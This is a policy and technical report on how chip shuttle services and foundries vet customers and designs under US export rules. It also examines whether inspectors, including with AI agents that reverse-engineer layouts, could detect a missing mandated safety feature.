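According to Ansell's *Run 2 Deadline Update and Reminder* (2026), wafer.space counts a design as submitted only once it has passed the precheck on the company's platform. The precheck program is also on GitHub, so customers can run it themselves first. wafer.space has made its design rule checks stricter for the third run, but it is unclear whether a design must also pass the density and antenna checks. Customers submit a GDSII file, according to CNX Software's *wafer.space lets you design your custom silicon just for $7 per die* (2025). If that is all they send, wafer.space has no netlist to compare with the layout. Only customers who want their chips mounted on circuit boards must use the standard pad ring.

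Efabless sent chipIgnite projects to the foundry only after they passed the precheck, according to its *Program Overview*. ChipFoundry probably does the same, since it describes its own precheck as a step before submission. Users can skip any of the tests when they run the precheck on their own computers, and ChipFoundry does not specify in that description which tests a final design must pass.

Tiny Tapeout requires designs to follow the published specifications for each run. Designers who draw their own layout start from a template, and Tiny Tapeout's *Analog Specs* tells them not to move or resize the template's pins. But under Tiny Tapeout's *Terms and Conditions*, last updated in October 2024, the company has no duty to "verify, review, test or otherwise evaluate" a design. It can refuse a design for any reason, and a customer who has already paid then gets a voucher for a later run.

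Europractice works through four regional centres, in Belgium, Germany, France and Ireland. Under its *Terms & Conditions*, a centre can accept a design only after checking it for errors and receiving a signed registration form. The contract mentions design rule, layout-versus-schematic and electrical rule checks (the last look for faults such as an unconnected input).

Operators have little time for anything beyond automated tests. The schedule in wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 1* allowed two days between the deadline for final layouts, on 3 December 2025, and delivery to GlobalFoundries. If every customer had submitted at the deadline, one reviewer working two eight-hour days on nothing else could have spent 24 minutes on each of the run's 40 slots. Customers could submit earlier, but they could buy a slot as late as 28 November (Ansell, 2025, *Less than 48 hours to go!*).

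IHP took longer over its free runs in 2024 and 2025, running automated tests for a few hours and then spending around ten days choosing among the designs that passed. Its criteria included documentation quality and whether a design was new, so the first analogue-to-digital converter, for example, would earn extra points. Somebody therefore had to look at what each circuit did, if only to choose a varied set.

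### Checking who the customer is

Under Efabless's old rules, an open kit meant weaker identity checks. According to Efabless's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone who wanted a foundry's restricted kit had to prove their identity and location, usually through a LinkedIn profile that staff reviewed. Customers of the free runs and chipIgnite did not need a verified account. Efabless still applied US export controls when it reviewed a shuttle, and some unverified users were not eligible. Efabless's *Terms of Service* (2017) also required users to be at least 18 and to give true registration details.

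Tiny Tapeout relies mainly on what customers declare. Customers promise that they are not in a country under broad sanctions, such as Iran, North Korea or Russia, and are not on several US government lists of restricted parties. They also promise that no listed party controls them or owns at least half of them. Tiny Tapeout can demand documents to verify any of this, but its terms do not require it to check every customer.

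Crowd Supply collects the delivery address when it sells a wafer.space slot, so it can apply its ban on shipping to restricted countries. The address shows where the chips will go first, but not who will eventually use them.

Europractice requires someone authorised to commit the customer to sign its registration form. Its centres can also ask for a letter of credit or a bank guarantee, which would be hard for an unknown individual to provide.

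SkyWater's *Terms and Conditions* apply to organisations that buy directly from the foundry without a separate master agreement. The buyer promises that none of its employees, owners, agents or sources of funding is on the main US sanctions list. This promise covers more people than a check of the buyer's name would, but it does not clearly cover a person who rents a slot from ChipFoundry. A regular customer like ChipFoundry may have a master agreement with different terms.

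### Asking what the chip is for

Europractice has the most detailed rules on use. Its customers agree to complete "any questionnaire required" to establish whether a chip is a dual-use item, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Some orders may not need a questionnaire. EU Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items. If a chip needs an export licence, the centre tries to obtain one and does not have to deliver the chip without it.

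The same contract bars three kinds of use:

- nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and missiles
- military use in a country under an arms embargo, including China
- threats to public security, including terrorism, cyber-surveillance and human rights violations

Military work in other countries is therefore not automatically forbidden. Customers also may not pass chips on if they know or suspect that the recipient is involved in the barred activities.

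Tiny Tapeout's customers promise that their design does not fall under ITAR, the US rules for military goods. They also promise that, if the ordinary export rules apply, the design is EAR99 or subject only to anti-terrorism controls. Customers can honestly promise this only after classifying the design. The terms also rule out "harmful or malicious components" and illegal purposes.

SkyWater's terms include a disclaimer that its products are not intended or authorised for weapons, nuclear installations or medical systems unless SkyWater agrees in writing. The disclaimer protects SkyWater from lawsuits by making the buyer pay for any resulting claims. It does not require anyone to investigate the buyer's plans.

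IHP listed "potential export restrictions" among the mandatory criteria for its free runs but did not explain how it assessed them. It has more control after delivery because, according to Halfacree, borrowers need written approval to lend the chips to anyone else, and IHP can ask for them back.

Neither wafer.space nor ChipFoundry appears to have published a contract for slot buyers. The menu on wafer.space's website has no page for terms or export rules. Both companies may provide terms, or ask how the chips will be used, when a customer places an order.

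None of the published contracts mentions mandated features, but Tiny Tapeout's customers promise that their designs comply with all applicable laws, and SkyWater's direct buyers promise the same about their use of the products. If a law required a feature and a customer left it out, these promises would probably give the company grounds to act, though it would first have to find out about the omission.

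### Review by the customer's own institution

University researchers often have to answer harder questions from their own university than from a shuttle operator. The Georgia Institute of Technology requires an export review if the chip will be made abroad, the design will leave the university, or the foundry asks for one. Its *Export Questionnaire for Chip Fabrication*, dated September 2024, has 13 numbered questions, and each design needs its own form.

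The researcher describes the product and its final use, with "baseband for mobile phone" as a model answer. Other questions cover weapons, military adaptation, encryption, who will receive the chip and who paid for the design. The researcher must also disclose whether the end user is in China, Russia or any of eight other countries. Designers of certain high-frequency amplifiers give the peak power and operating frequency, and sometimes attach a graph of one against the other.

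A specialist office reviews the answers to the questionnaire. Georgia Tech's 2020 *Export Control eRouting Module Submission and Review Procedures For Chip Fabrication* makes the professor responsible for the answers even if a student fills in the form. The design name must exactly match the one sent to the foundry so staff can connect the two records. But the instructions ask for only the questionnaire to be attached, not the layout, so a false answer could go unnoticed.

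Part of the questionnaire comes from GlobalFoundries' requirements for its customers. The professor certifies that, without US government permission, they will not knowingly let chips go to Huawei, certain other listed organisations, Russia, Belarus or supercomputers in China. According to the form, US rules apply to chips from GlobalFoundries' factories in Singapore and Dresden, and the Singapore factory makes wafer.space's chips. If wafer.space signs a similar statement for a whole run, what it can certify depends on what it has learned from slot buyers.

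A government that required chips to include certain features could use university reviews to help enforce the rule. Georgia Tech already asks for detailed measurements of amplifiers, so it could also ask whether a chip contains a required safety function. This would cover researchers at institutions with an export office, but not someone who designs chips at home.

### Publication as a form of review

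Tiny Tapeout publishes every design and its documentation, which customers must release under terms compatible with the Apache 2.0 licence. This lets outsiders inspect them, as they could with the designs on Google's free runs.

For its free runs, IHP also planned to keep chip samples in a depot, from which "literally anyone" could borrow one, test it and publish the results. A sceptical outsider could then compare the manufactured chip with the published files.

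This only works if somebody looks at the published designs. Spending half an hour on each of the almost 1,900 designs in Tiny Tapeout's ordinary runs between January and November 2026 would take about 950 hours, or nearly six months of full-time work. The two openly labelled hardware Trojans on the 2024 run were sent for manufacture. That was reasonable if they were teaching examples, but it shows that a suspicious title does not by itself stop a design. Hand-drawn layouts are also harder to read than Verilog.

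Publishing a design is optional at wafer.space, and about a quarter of the slots on its first run had no public project. Outsiders cannot review those designs before manufacture and may never learn what they do.

### Following one order

The table follows a hypothetical case in which a person without a university or company orders a full slot on wafer.space's third run and keeps the design closed. It combines known steps with some inference because no public account covers such an order from start to finish.

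| Step | Who takes part | What they probably learn |
|---|---|---|
| Download the kit and tools | GitHub | An internet address, and an account name if the person logs in |
| Design the chip and run the precheck at home | Nobody else | Nothing |
| Buy the slot for $8,000 | Crowd Supply and a payment company | Name, delivery address, payment details and slot size |
| Upload the layout | wafer.space | The platform account, the complete layout and the test results |
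| Make the wafers | GlobalFoundries | The combined layout, with wafer.space as the customer |
| Cut the wafers and mount any chips | wafer.space's partner firms | The size of the dies and the position of their contacts |
| Deliver the chips | A courier and customs officials | Name, address, declared contents and value |

A chip may be made without any company in this chain learning what it is for. Crowd Supply knows who the buyer is but doesn't need to see the layout. GlobalFoundries, which has the layout, may not know who the buyer is. wafer.space can most easily link the buyer to the layout, because it has to match each upload to a paid slot. It could also ask what the chip is for, and customers may mention it in its online chat groups.

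The same person would reveal more elsewhere. At Tiny Tapeout, anyone could read the design. At Europractice, the person would have to sign a registration form and might have to complete the dual-use questionnaire. A Georgia Tech researcher placing the same order would also have to describe the chip's use to the export office, because the chip would be made in Singapore.

wafer.space, which lets customers keep their designs secret, also supplies far more chips per order than Tiny Tapeout or IHP's open-source runs.

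## What does export law require foundries to find out about customers and chips?

Shuttle operators check customers mostly because their own contracts require it. Foundries also have legal duties, the most detailed of which come from US export law. US export law applies to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore because they depend on American equipment and software. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the Export Administration Regulations can cover a foreign-made chip if its maker used certain US technology or tools.

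BIS, which enforces the regulations, keeps an Entity List of organisations that suppliers generally need a licence to serve. The Chinese electronics company Huawei has been on it since 2019. A listed company may try to get round this by using a front customer, a buyer who orders chips for a party the foundry may not serve. Most of what BIS has told foundries since 2022 is about detecting such buyers.

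### Comparing new layouts with old ones

On 16 August 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) published advice for foundries on warning signs, which it calls red flags. One is a new customer sending a design similar to one the foundry has already received from a company on the Entity List. BIS suggested that foundries consider comparing incoming GDSII files with their library of earlier ones to find any that "approximate or match" a listed company's design.

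The comparison is optional, but a foundry that finds a match cannot easily claim later that it suspected nothing. If a foundry knows that a listed company is using a third party to hide its involvement, BIS tells the foundry to refuse the order or submit the facts in a licence application.

This method works best when a company loses access to a foundry and resubmits the same design there under another name. It doesn't work for a new design, because the library contains nothing like it. A foundry that never worked for the listed company has none of its old files to search, and a young shuttle operator such as wafer.space has few old files of any kind.

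### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

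In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), treated the diversion as established and called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. He wrote that Sophgo had ordered the wafers as if for its own products, and that the same die was also in the later Ascend 910C. He valued the wafers at roughly $500 million, using a figure from SemiAnalysis.

Moolenaar gives the number of dies only as "millions". Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million. Rough arithmetic gives a similar number. If a 7 nm wafer cost about $10,000, $500 million would pay for 50,000 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 60 dies of the largest printable size, so 50,000 wafers would hold about three million. Smaller dies would raise the total, and faulty ones would lower it.

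US law allows penalties of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, or $1 billion for transactions worth $500 million. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Moolenaar still described the penalty as "potential" in August 2026, and there appears to have been no public settlement by early December. According to his letter, TSMC has also cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

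TSMC had made Huawei's first Ascend 910 before the ban, so it probably had a related layout on file. It is unclear whether TSMC compared Sophgo's files with that layout, or whether the newer die was similar enough to stand out. TechInsights discovered the match by examining a finished product, after TSMC had shipped the dies.

### The presumption about advanced chips

BIS responded in January 2025 with what the industry calls the foundry due diligence rule. Until then, foundries relied heavily on what customers told them about a chip's performance. BIS had added a red flag in 2023 for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked close to the processor, but it later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

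The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries found it hard to check customers' claims. A contract might forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and performance is difficult to judge from that file anyway. If another company packaged the dies, the foundry might never learn what they became part of. BIS therefore chose the process node and the number of transistors as criteria, because manufacturers can verify both themselves.

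The rule works in four steps:

1. The foundry determines whether it is making an advanced logic chip. This means a chip that processes data rather than just storing it, made at the 16/14 nm node or below or with non-planar transistors. (A planar transistor lies flat in the silicon. Non-planar types, such as those with a raised fin, stand up from it.)
2. If so, the foundry must presume that the chip exceeds the limits on total processing performance (TPP) and that it is meant for data centres.
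3. The foundry can overcome this presumption if a sufficiently trusted company vouches for the chip.
4. If nobody suitable does, the foundry must follow the licence rules for an AI chip, even if the customer says it is for a television.

The presumption also applies to packaging companies. Three kinds of company can vouch for a chip.

| Who vouches | Main condition | What the company confirms |
|---|---|---|
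| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or it counts as "authorised" | The chip's performance is below the limits |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | The finished package has fewer transistors than the limit |
| A packaging company | It is one of 24 that BIS has approved | The finished package has fewer transistors than the limit |

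The limit is 30 billion transistors. For a package without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion for exports from 2029 on. The January text gives no separate figure for 2028. The count includes every advanced logic die in the package because BIS worried that a customer could order dies just under the limit and have another company combine them.

The foundry can estimate the number of transistors on a die with a simple formula:

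approximate transistor count = transistors per mm² on that process × die area in mm²

This deliberately overestimates most designs' transistor counts, since few pack transistors as tightly as the process allows. TSMC's 7 nm process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches the 30 billion limit at about 333 mm². At 16 nm the density is closer to 30 million. A mask can print at most about 858 mm² in one exposure, which would hold fewer than 26 billion transistors at that density, so no 16 nm die printed in a single exposure could reach the limit.

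In borderline cases the foundry can use design software to estimate the number from the layout file. The rule doesn't use the layout for anything else, such as checking whether a chip contains a particular circuit.

### Approved and authorised designers

BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Boeing and Sony. Others can apply if they have designed chips or have credible plans to do so. Applicants must describe their owners, their ties to governments and armed forces, and the advanced chips they expect to make. They must also keep records and accept inspections by US officials. A company cannot qualify if it or its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

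"Authorised" status is a temporary alternative for companies that BIS has not yet vetted. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company from China or another embargoed country, and give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. Originally, a designer that wanted this status after 13 April 2026 also had to apply for full approval, and could then remain authorised for 180 days.

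A week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it to the end of the year. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) says companies needed more time to apply and the agency needed more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

These conditions would probably have stopped Sophgo's orders. As a Chinese company, it could not have vouched for its own chips. Moolenaar's letter describes the goods as unpackaged dies, so TSMC could not have relied on its own packaging either. TSMC would have needed either a licence or an approved packaging company to count the transistors in the finished processor.

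A front customer based in an allied country but secretly Chinese-owned would be harder to detect. The foundry would have to uncover the Chinese ownership, and the rule includes a questionnaire to help.

### The customer questionnaire

The form has 21 yes-or-no questions about each authorised designer. The foundry sends the answers to BIS in a quarterly report, along with the names of the chips it presumes to be controlled and how many it sold. A "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must resolve before going ahead.

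The questions fall into four groups:

- The first group tests whether the company is real. For example, the foundry must say whether the company lacks a website, uses an email address without its own domain, or has a phone number from a different country than its address. It must also look for public records that contradict the company's account of its business.
- Another group compares the company's name, address and senior staff with the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines several lists of restricted parties.
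- The third group covers parents, subsidiaries, ultimate owners and other parties to the deal, especially any based in Macau or an embargoed country.
- The last group covers suspicious orders. An order may be too large for the company, a payment may come from an uninvolved third country, or the buyer may be paying more than the market price.

Most of these questions need only a web search and some company records. They are good at exposing a hastily created shell company, but less useful against an established business ordering for somebody else. The ownership questions might reveal such a buyer if the records are accurate. Only two of the 21 questions are about use: whether the stated use suits the customer's business, and whether the customer has refused to discuss it.

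### The 2026 dispute over enforcement

The January 2025 foundry rule set out when foundries should treat a chip as a controlled AI chip, but the requirement for a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same month. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Alper reported for Reuters in August 2026 that this had created uncertainty about enforcement of the foundry rule too.

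Members of Congress from both parties complained about the foundry rules in 2026. In June, two senators asked for tighter rules on foundries that make AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to the Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July letter that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of its licence requirement (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She feared that foundries could again supply unvetted intermediaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

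Warren also noted that BIS had published guidance on 17 June in a file whose name began with "fdd", the abbreviation for foundry due diligence, although the guidance did not mention the foundry rule. BIS later renamed the file. Warren thought this suggested that the agency had considered guidance on the subject and dropped it. She acknowledged that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had testified that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would break US rules, but she complained that he had not confirmed whether BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

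Moolenaar, a Republican, agreed that the legal position was unclear and asked BIS either to state that the licence requirement still applied or to write a new one. But he wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule, so the letters are better evidence of a legal gap than of foundries exploiting it.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but it also changes the foundry rule. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November 2026 even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

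Transistor counts by a foundry or packaging company can no longer overcome the presumption for designers that are based in certain countries or have an ultimate parent there. These countries are Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and those on three US lists of concern, which include China and Russia. A report by 이 (2026) in the Korean trade newspaper ETNews, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, explains that these designers can now overcome the presumption only through approved or authorised status.

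A designer in Malaysia with no Chinese parent company can apply for approval, but a Chinese designer cannot qualify under the January 2025 criteria. The foundry therefore needs a licence to ship the Chinese designer's chip unless another exception applies, even if it is a small 16 nm chip with far fewer than 30 billion transistors.

The new rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. It replaces them with the older licence requirements for countries of concern and new ones for the five added countries. Foundries now have a clear rule for the places that worried Warren. The presumption may now matter less for an independent designer in a country such as Germany, since a foundry might not need a licence to send the designer an AI chip.

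The change had an immediate effect at TSMC. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that the company ordered affected work at 16 nm and below halted unless customers obtain US licences. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips do not need HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with the new rules and did not comment on market rumours. Samsung also suspended some shipments, according to the Financial Times.

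TSMC has instructed staff to look beyond the process node and examine more closely where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, which firms package the chips and what routes the shipments take. These checks also apply to orders through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November.

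Industry mainly objects that the rule affects ordinary products. Car makers and electronics companies still use many 16 nm and 14 nm chips, and *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) warns of consequences for phones, televisions and cars. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), which relays a Nikkei Asia report, says TSMC also held back some orders from designers outside China while it checked them. According to ETNews, smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count exemption, and Korean foundries and packaging companies fear losing those designers' business.

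*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, raises similar concerns about the regulation as a whole. It says that some of the changes were unexpected and will have major implications for many industries. It encourages companies to consider submitting their concerns before the comment period ends.

The objection about ordinary products seems valid for simple chips at 16 nm, because no single die on that process could have reached the old limit. But a transistor count does not identify the final customer. BIS accepted some loss of accuracy about the chip to gain more control over who can order it.

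### A 180 nm chip under the same rules

The presumption does not apply to a chip on a wafer.space run, because GlobalFoundries' open process is at 180 nm, far from the 16/14 nm threshold, and uses planar transistors. SkyWater's and IHP's 130 nm processes and ICsprout's 55 nm process are outside the presumption for the same reasons. wafer.space is based in Singapore, which now needs licences for advanced chips, but only for those above the performance limits. A full slot packed with multipliers would fall short of those limits by a factor of more than a thousand.

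The transistor count leads to the same result. SkyWater's densest common cells fit about 160,000 gates per square millimetre, and a simple gate has four transistors. Even at that density, a 20.14 mm² die would hold about 13 million transistors, roughly 1/2,300 of the limit. The rule counts only transistors on dies made at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors, so it would not count these anyway.

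More general duties still apply, as the following comparison shows. The comparison covers only the rules described here, and a 180 nm chip may need a licence for another reason, such as encryption or a military purpose.

| Rule or guidance | 7 nm logic chip | 180 nm shuttle chip |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption that it is an AI chip | Yes | No |
| 21-question form and quarterly report | For authorised designers | No |
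| Comparison with listed companies' layouts | Recommended | Recommended |
| Screening of all parties against US lists | Strongly encouraged | Strongly encouraged |
| Limits on supplying listed companies | Yes | Yes, if US rules cover the chip |
| Bans on support for certain weapons and military intelligence work | Yes | Yes |
| Check for a mandated feature | No | No |

The August 2022 guidance's advice on comparing layouts applies to old processes too, because the guidance does not mention a process node. It also notes that Americans working at a foreign foundry are barred from supporting certain weapons or military intelligence activities, even when US export rules do not cover the chip.

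On a shared run, a foundry can screen only the names it receives, which may not include the slot buyers. wafer.space and Crowd Supply are better placed to check those buyers, but neither has to complete the 21-question form for a 180 nm order.

The form would not suit their customers well in any case, because the answers would raise red flags about many harmless orders. A hobbyist may have no website or company email domain, and 1,000 chips is a lot for one person. An operator could learn more by asking who else is paying for the chips or will receive them.

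The presumption depends on the process rather than on whether customers share a wafer, so it also covers shared runs at newer nodes. It has no minimum die size, so it applies even to the 1 mm² of TSMC's 16 nm process that Europractice sells. A European university could probably overcome the presumption by becoming an authorised designer, and the questionnaire and quarterly reports would then apply.

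A foundry could follow all of these rules and still not discover that a chip lacks a legally required feature. Suppose a law required AI chips to include a location check, and an approved designer left it out. The designer could still truthfully confirm the chip's performance, and the transistor count would hardly change. The export rules require the foundry to find out who the customer is and how powerful the chip is, but not whether it contains a required circuit.

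A government could adapt the presumption by telling foundries to treat every advanced chip as non-compliant until a trusted company confirmed that the chip had the feature. An approved designer would have a reason to be honest, since it could lose its status. But if the rule kept the 16/14 nm threshold, it would not cover any chip made with today's open kits.

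## Could an inspector tell from the layout that a required feature is missing?

Existing automated checks ignore a circuit's purpose, but an inspector with the complete layout file has enough information to rebuild the circuit.

### From shapes back to gates

In a layout, a transistor appears wherever a strip of polysilicon, which acts as its switch, crosses an area of specially treated silicon. Four transistors in a certain arrangement make a NAND gate. With the PDK, a program can recognise such arrangements or match whole standard cells against the published library. It can then follow the metal wires from cell to cell to produce a netlist, as layout-versus-schematic checks already do.

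The netlist fully describes the digital circuit but not its purpose. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step of chip design discards information. Synthesis removes the names, the division into modules and the grouping of bits into numbers, so a 32-bit counter becomes 32 separate flip-flops with some logic between them. Some layout files still contain names, but an inspector cannot count on finding them.

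AI agents can now do the extraction with ordinary free software. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol wrote and debugged its own extraction program for a nameless layout on SkyWater's process. Starting from the layout instead of a ready-made netlist raised the median time for the whole task from 25 to 37 minutes. In a separate trial, Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a small accelerator for softmax, a neural network calculation that turns scores into proportions. The design had about 1,900 gates and used the academic 7 nm kit. The model produced readable code in under ten minutes, and the code matched the original over more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles.

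### Working out what the gates do

Analysts usually divide a netlist into groups of gates, identify the groups, and work out how they operate together. They can identify a group by comparing it with a library of known circuits. Designers can build the same function from different gates, so some programs compare behaviour as well as wiring. *HAL* (2025) describes an open-source tool that searches netlists for common ciphers and tries to identify each one from its substitution tables. The tool also looks for adders, counters and similar circuits, and uses a mathematical solver to confirm what they do.

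Another technique is to regroup flip-flops into registers, each of which stores one value. The flip-flops in a register usually share a clock signal and exchange data with the same neighbouring registers. *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) also uses their position in the layout, because design software tends to place the bits of a register close together. On nine designs with 151 to 22,203 flip-flops, the agreement between its groups and the true ones, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.95, compared with 0.86 for an established method that ignores position. On 60 other designs, it averaged 0.90, against 0.87. No design took more than eight minutes.

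These scores depend heavily on how the designer set up the synthesis software. Many chips save power by switching off the clock to idle registers, which gives the flip-flops in each register a recognisable shared signal. When Xu and Pagliarini rebuilt the same designs without this technique, the average scores fell to 0.65 and 0.57.

Machine learning can also classify gates one by one. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026) treats the netlist as a graph, with gates as points and wires as links. A neural network trained on circuits where every gate's module is known learns to predict a gate's module from the gates nearby. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) uses a similar network to find state registers, which record what stage of a procedure a circuit has reached, and reports that the method can handle millions of gates.

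A classifier only makes a prediction, whereas formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a circuit behaves. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, combine AI with such proofs. Their system cuts a netlist into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next values of some related registers. AI agents rewrite the pieces as short Verilog, and a checker either proves each version equivalent to the original gates or returns a counterexample. A gate-by-gate copy would pass this test too, so the researchers also measured

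R = 1 − (Boolean operators in the new code) / (Boolean operators in the netlist)

and counted a result as a success only if R was above 60%. The system succeeded at least once for 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and circuit. The largest circuit it recovered had 4,909 gates, although an earlier version managed one with 20,794, a cut-down Intel 80386 processor, in one of two attempts. With the cheapest model, the median run cost less than a dollar. The researchers present this as a way to steal designs, but an inspector could use it too.

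An inspector would still have to judge whether the recovered circuit meets a requirement. The closest published test is an audit task from Zhou and colleagues. An agent received the specification of a circuit with 2,072 cells and a version of the circuit with eight deliberate defects. It had to write tests that would expose every defect but that the correct design would pass. GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in two of four valid runs working from the layout and three of five working from the netlist.

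The agents usually failed by missing faults. In 26 of the 29 failed audits of this circuit, which include runs by a DeepSeek model, the agent's tests let at least one hidden faulty version pass, while they rejected the correct design in only four. The AI provider's safety filters stopped seven of 44 GPT-6.1-sol runs, so an inspector using a commercial model might need special access.

GPT-6.1-sol relied heavily on the specification. Under one set of instructions, it spent only 2% of its actions analysing the netlist. It wrote its own model of the correct circuit from the specification and compared that model with the netlist in simulation. An inspector could check for a mandated feature in the same way if the law defined the feature's behaviour precisely.

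Published results should be read with some caution. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on recovering and analysing netlists and could reproduce the key results of only seven, mostly because the necessary code or data was missing. They found no system that automates the whole process, and they found that only experts working manually had done the last step, interpreting what a circuit is for. Nearly all the analysis methods also assume an error-free netlist, which is reasonable for an inspector who has the layout file but not for one working from microscope images.

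### Why absence is harder to judge

No published study appears to test whether an inspector can spot a missing safety feature, so this section relies on related work. An analyst can show that a chip contains a particular cipher by finding it once and confirming the match, but showing that the cipher is absent requires accounting for the whole chip and recognising every form the cipher could take. A search may miss a feature that is present because the designer built it in an unfamiliar way or because synthesis merged it with the surrounding logic.

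Even a good search program could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it recognises the feature in 95% of the chips that have it and never reports it in a chip that doesn't. In a batch of 1,000 chips where one lacks the feature, the program will flag about 51, and about 50 of them will have the feature. Somebody would have to examine all the flagged chips to find the one that lacks it.

A rule could require the customer to point out the feature and hand over the source code. The inspector would then only have to check that the feature is where the customer says it is, and could reject the design if the customer had nothing to show.

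This does not help if the customer says the chip is exempt. The inspector must then decide what kind of chip it is, which depends on the last step of the analysis, and that step is poorly automated. A grid of multipliers could be part of an AI accelerator, a radio or a camera. Counting the multipliers and calculating their peak performance is easier, so a rule with a performance threshold would suit layout inspection better than one based on intended use.

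Programmable chips are harder to inspect because their layout doesn't fully determine what they do. An FPGA such as the FABulous chip gets its function from a configuration file, called a bitstream, so its layout is the same whether the owner wants a motor controller or a cipher. Similarly, software determines much of what a general-purpose processor does. If the law allowed a mandated feature to be a program, the layout could at most show that the hardware is capable of running it. The inspector would also need the program and evidence that the chip cannot run without it.

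### Requiring an approved block

A government could avoid much of this interpretation by publishing the mandated feature as a finished layout and requiring an exact copy in every chip. Software would compare the customer's file with the approved shapes and report any difference. The inspector could then easily tell whether the block was present or missing, without needing to understand the circuit.

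Every chip on ChipFoundry's SKY130 runs already contains the same harness, called Caravel. A required block could be put in that harness, and the existing boundary check would cover it.

The share of space a safety block would take up depends on the service. *Wildcat* reports that the core of a small processor occupies about 0.2 mm² on SkyWater's process. A safety block of that size would take up 2% of a 10 mm² slot but would be about 12 times as large as a Tiny Tapeout tile. Tiny Tapeout could instead include one shared copy on each chip, while wafer.space would have to start reserving space for it.

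Someone would also have to draw and approve a separate version of the block for every process. Any flaw in an approved version would be in every chip that used it.

### Whether the block controls the chip

An exact copy of a safety block is useless if the rest of the chip can work without it. Suppose a proof checker should stop an accelerator from starting an unproved program. The checker sends a signal, *ok*, when it approves a program, and another signal, *run*, starts the accelerator. An inspector can trace the logic backwards from *run* to see whether *ok* is among the signals that affect it. The checker has no control over *run* if *ok* is missing, but even if *ok* is there, *run* might still turn on without approval in some situations.

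Formal verification can settle this for a given netlist. The inspector asks a solver to prove that

in every state the chip can reach after a reset, *run* = 1 only if *ok* = 1

If the statement is false, the solver can return a sequence of inputs that leads to the violation. Ordinary simulation might never test that sequence. A real requirement would be longer, because it would also specify which program the approval covered and when it expired.

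The size of the circuit limits what solvers can prove. Efe and colleagues' two final proofs for each circuit together took a median of two seconds and at most 251 seconds. A large shuttle chip might have half a million gates, about 100 times as many as the largest circuit on which their final system succeeded. Their proofs compared entire designs. A proof about two signals could be easier, but only if most of the chip doesn't affect those signals.

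The proof also covers only the statement the inspector chooses, so if the accelerator can start in more than one way, the inspector has to find and cover them all. The proof assumes that the gates work as labelled and that the chip runs at its intended voltage and clock speed.

An operator could leave inspectors fewer paths to check by giving the safety block control of something the customer's circuit cannot work without, such as its clock or its only connection to external memory. Tools for tracing a chip's clock wiring could also help. *Reversing the Clock* (2026) reports that this wiring reveals parts of a design's structure that the netlist alone does not, and suggests using it to detect ready-made blocks inside larger chips. The evidence comes from one old 450 nm chip, so the method needs testing on others.

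### Checking the finished chip

Approving a layout is of little use if the foundry makes a chip that differs from it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested whether microscope images could reveal such a difference, assuming the original layout was trustworthy. They used four chips with about 3.4 million standard cells in total.

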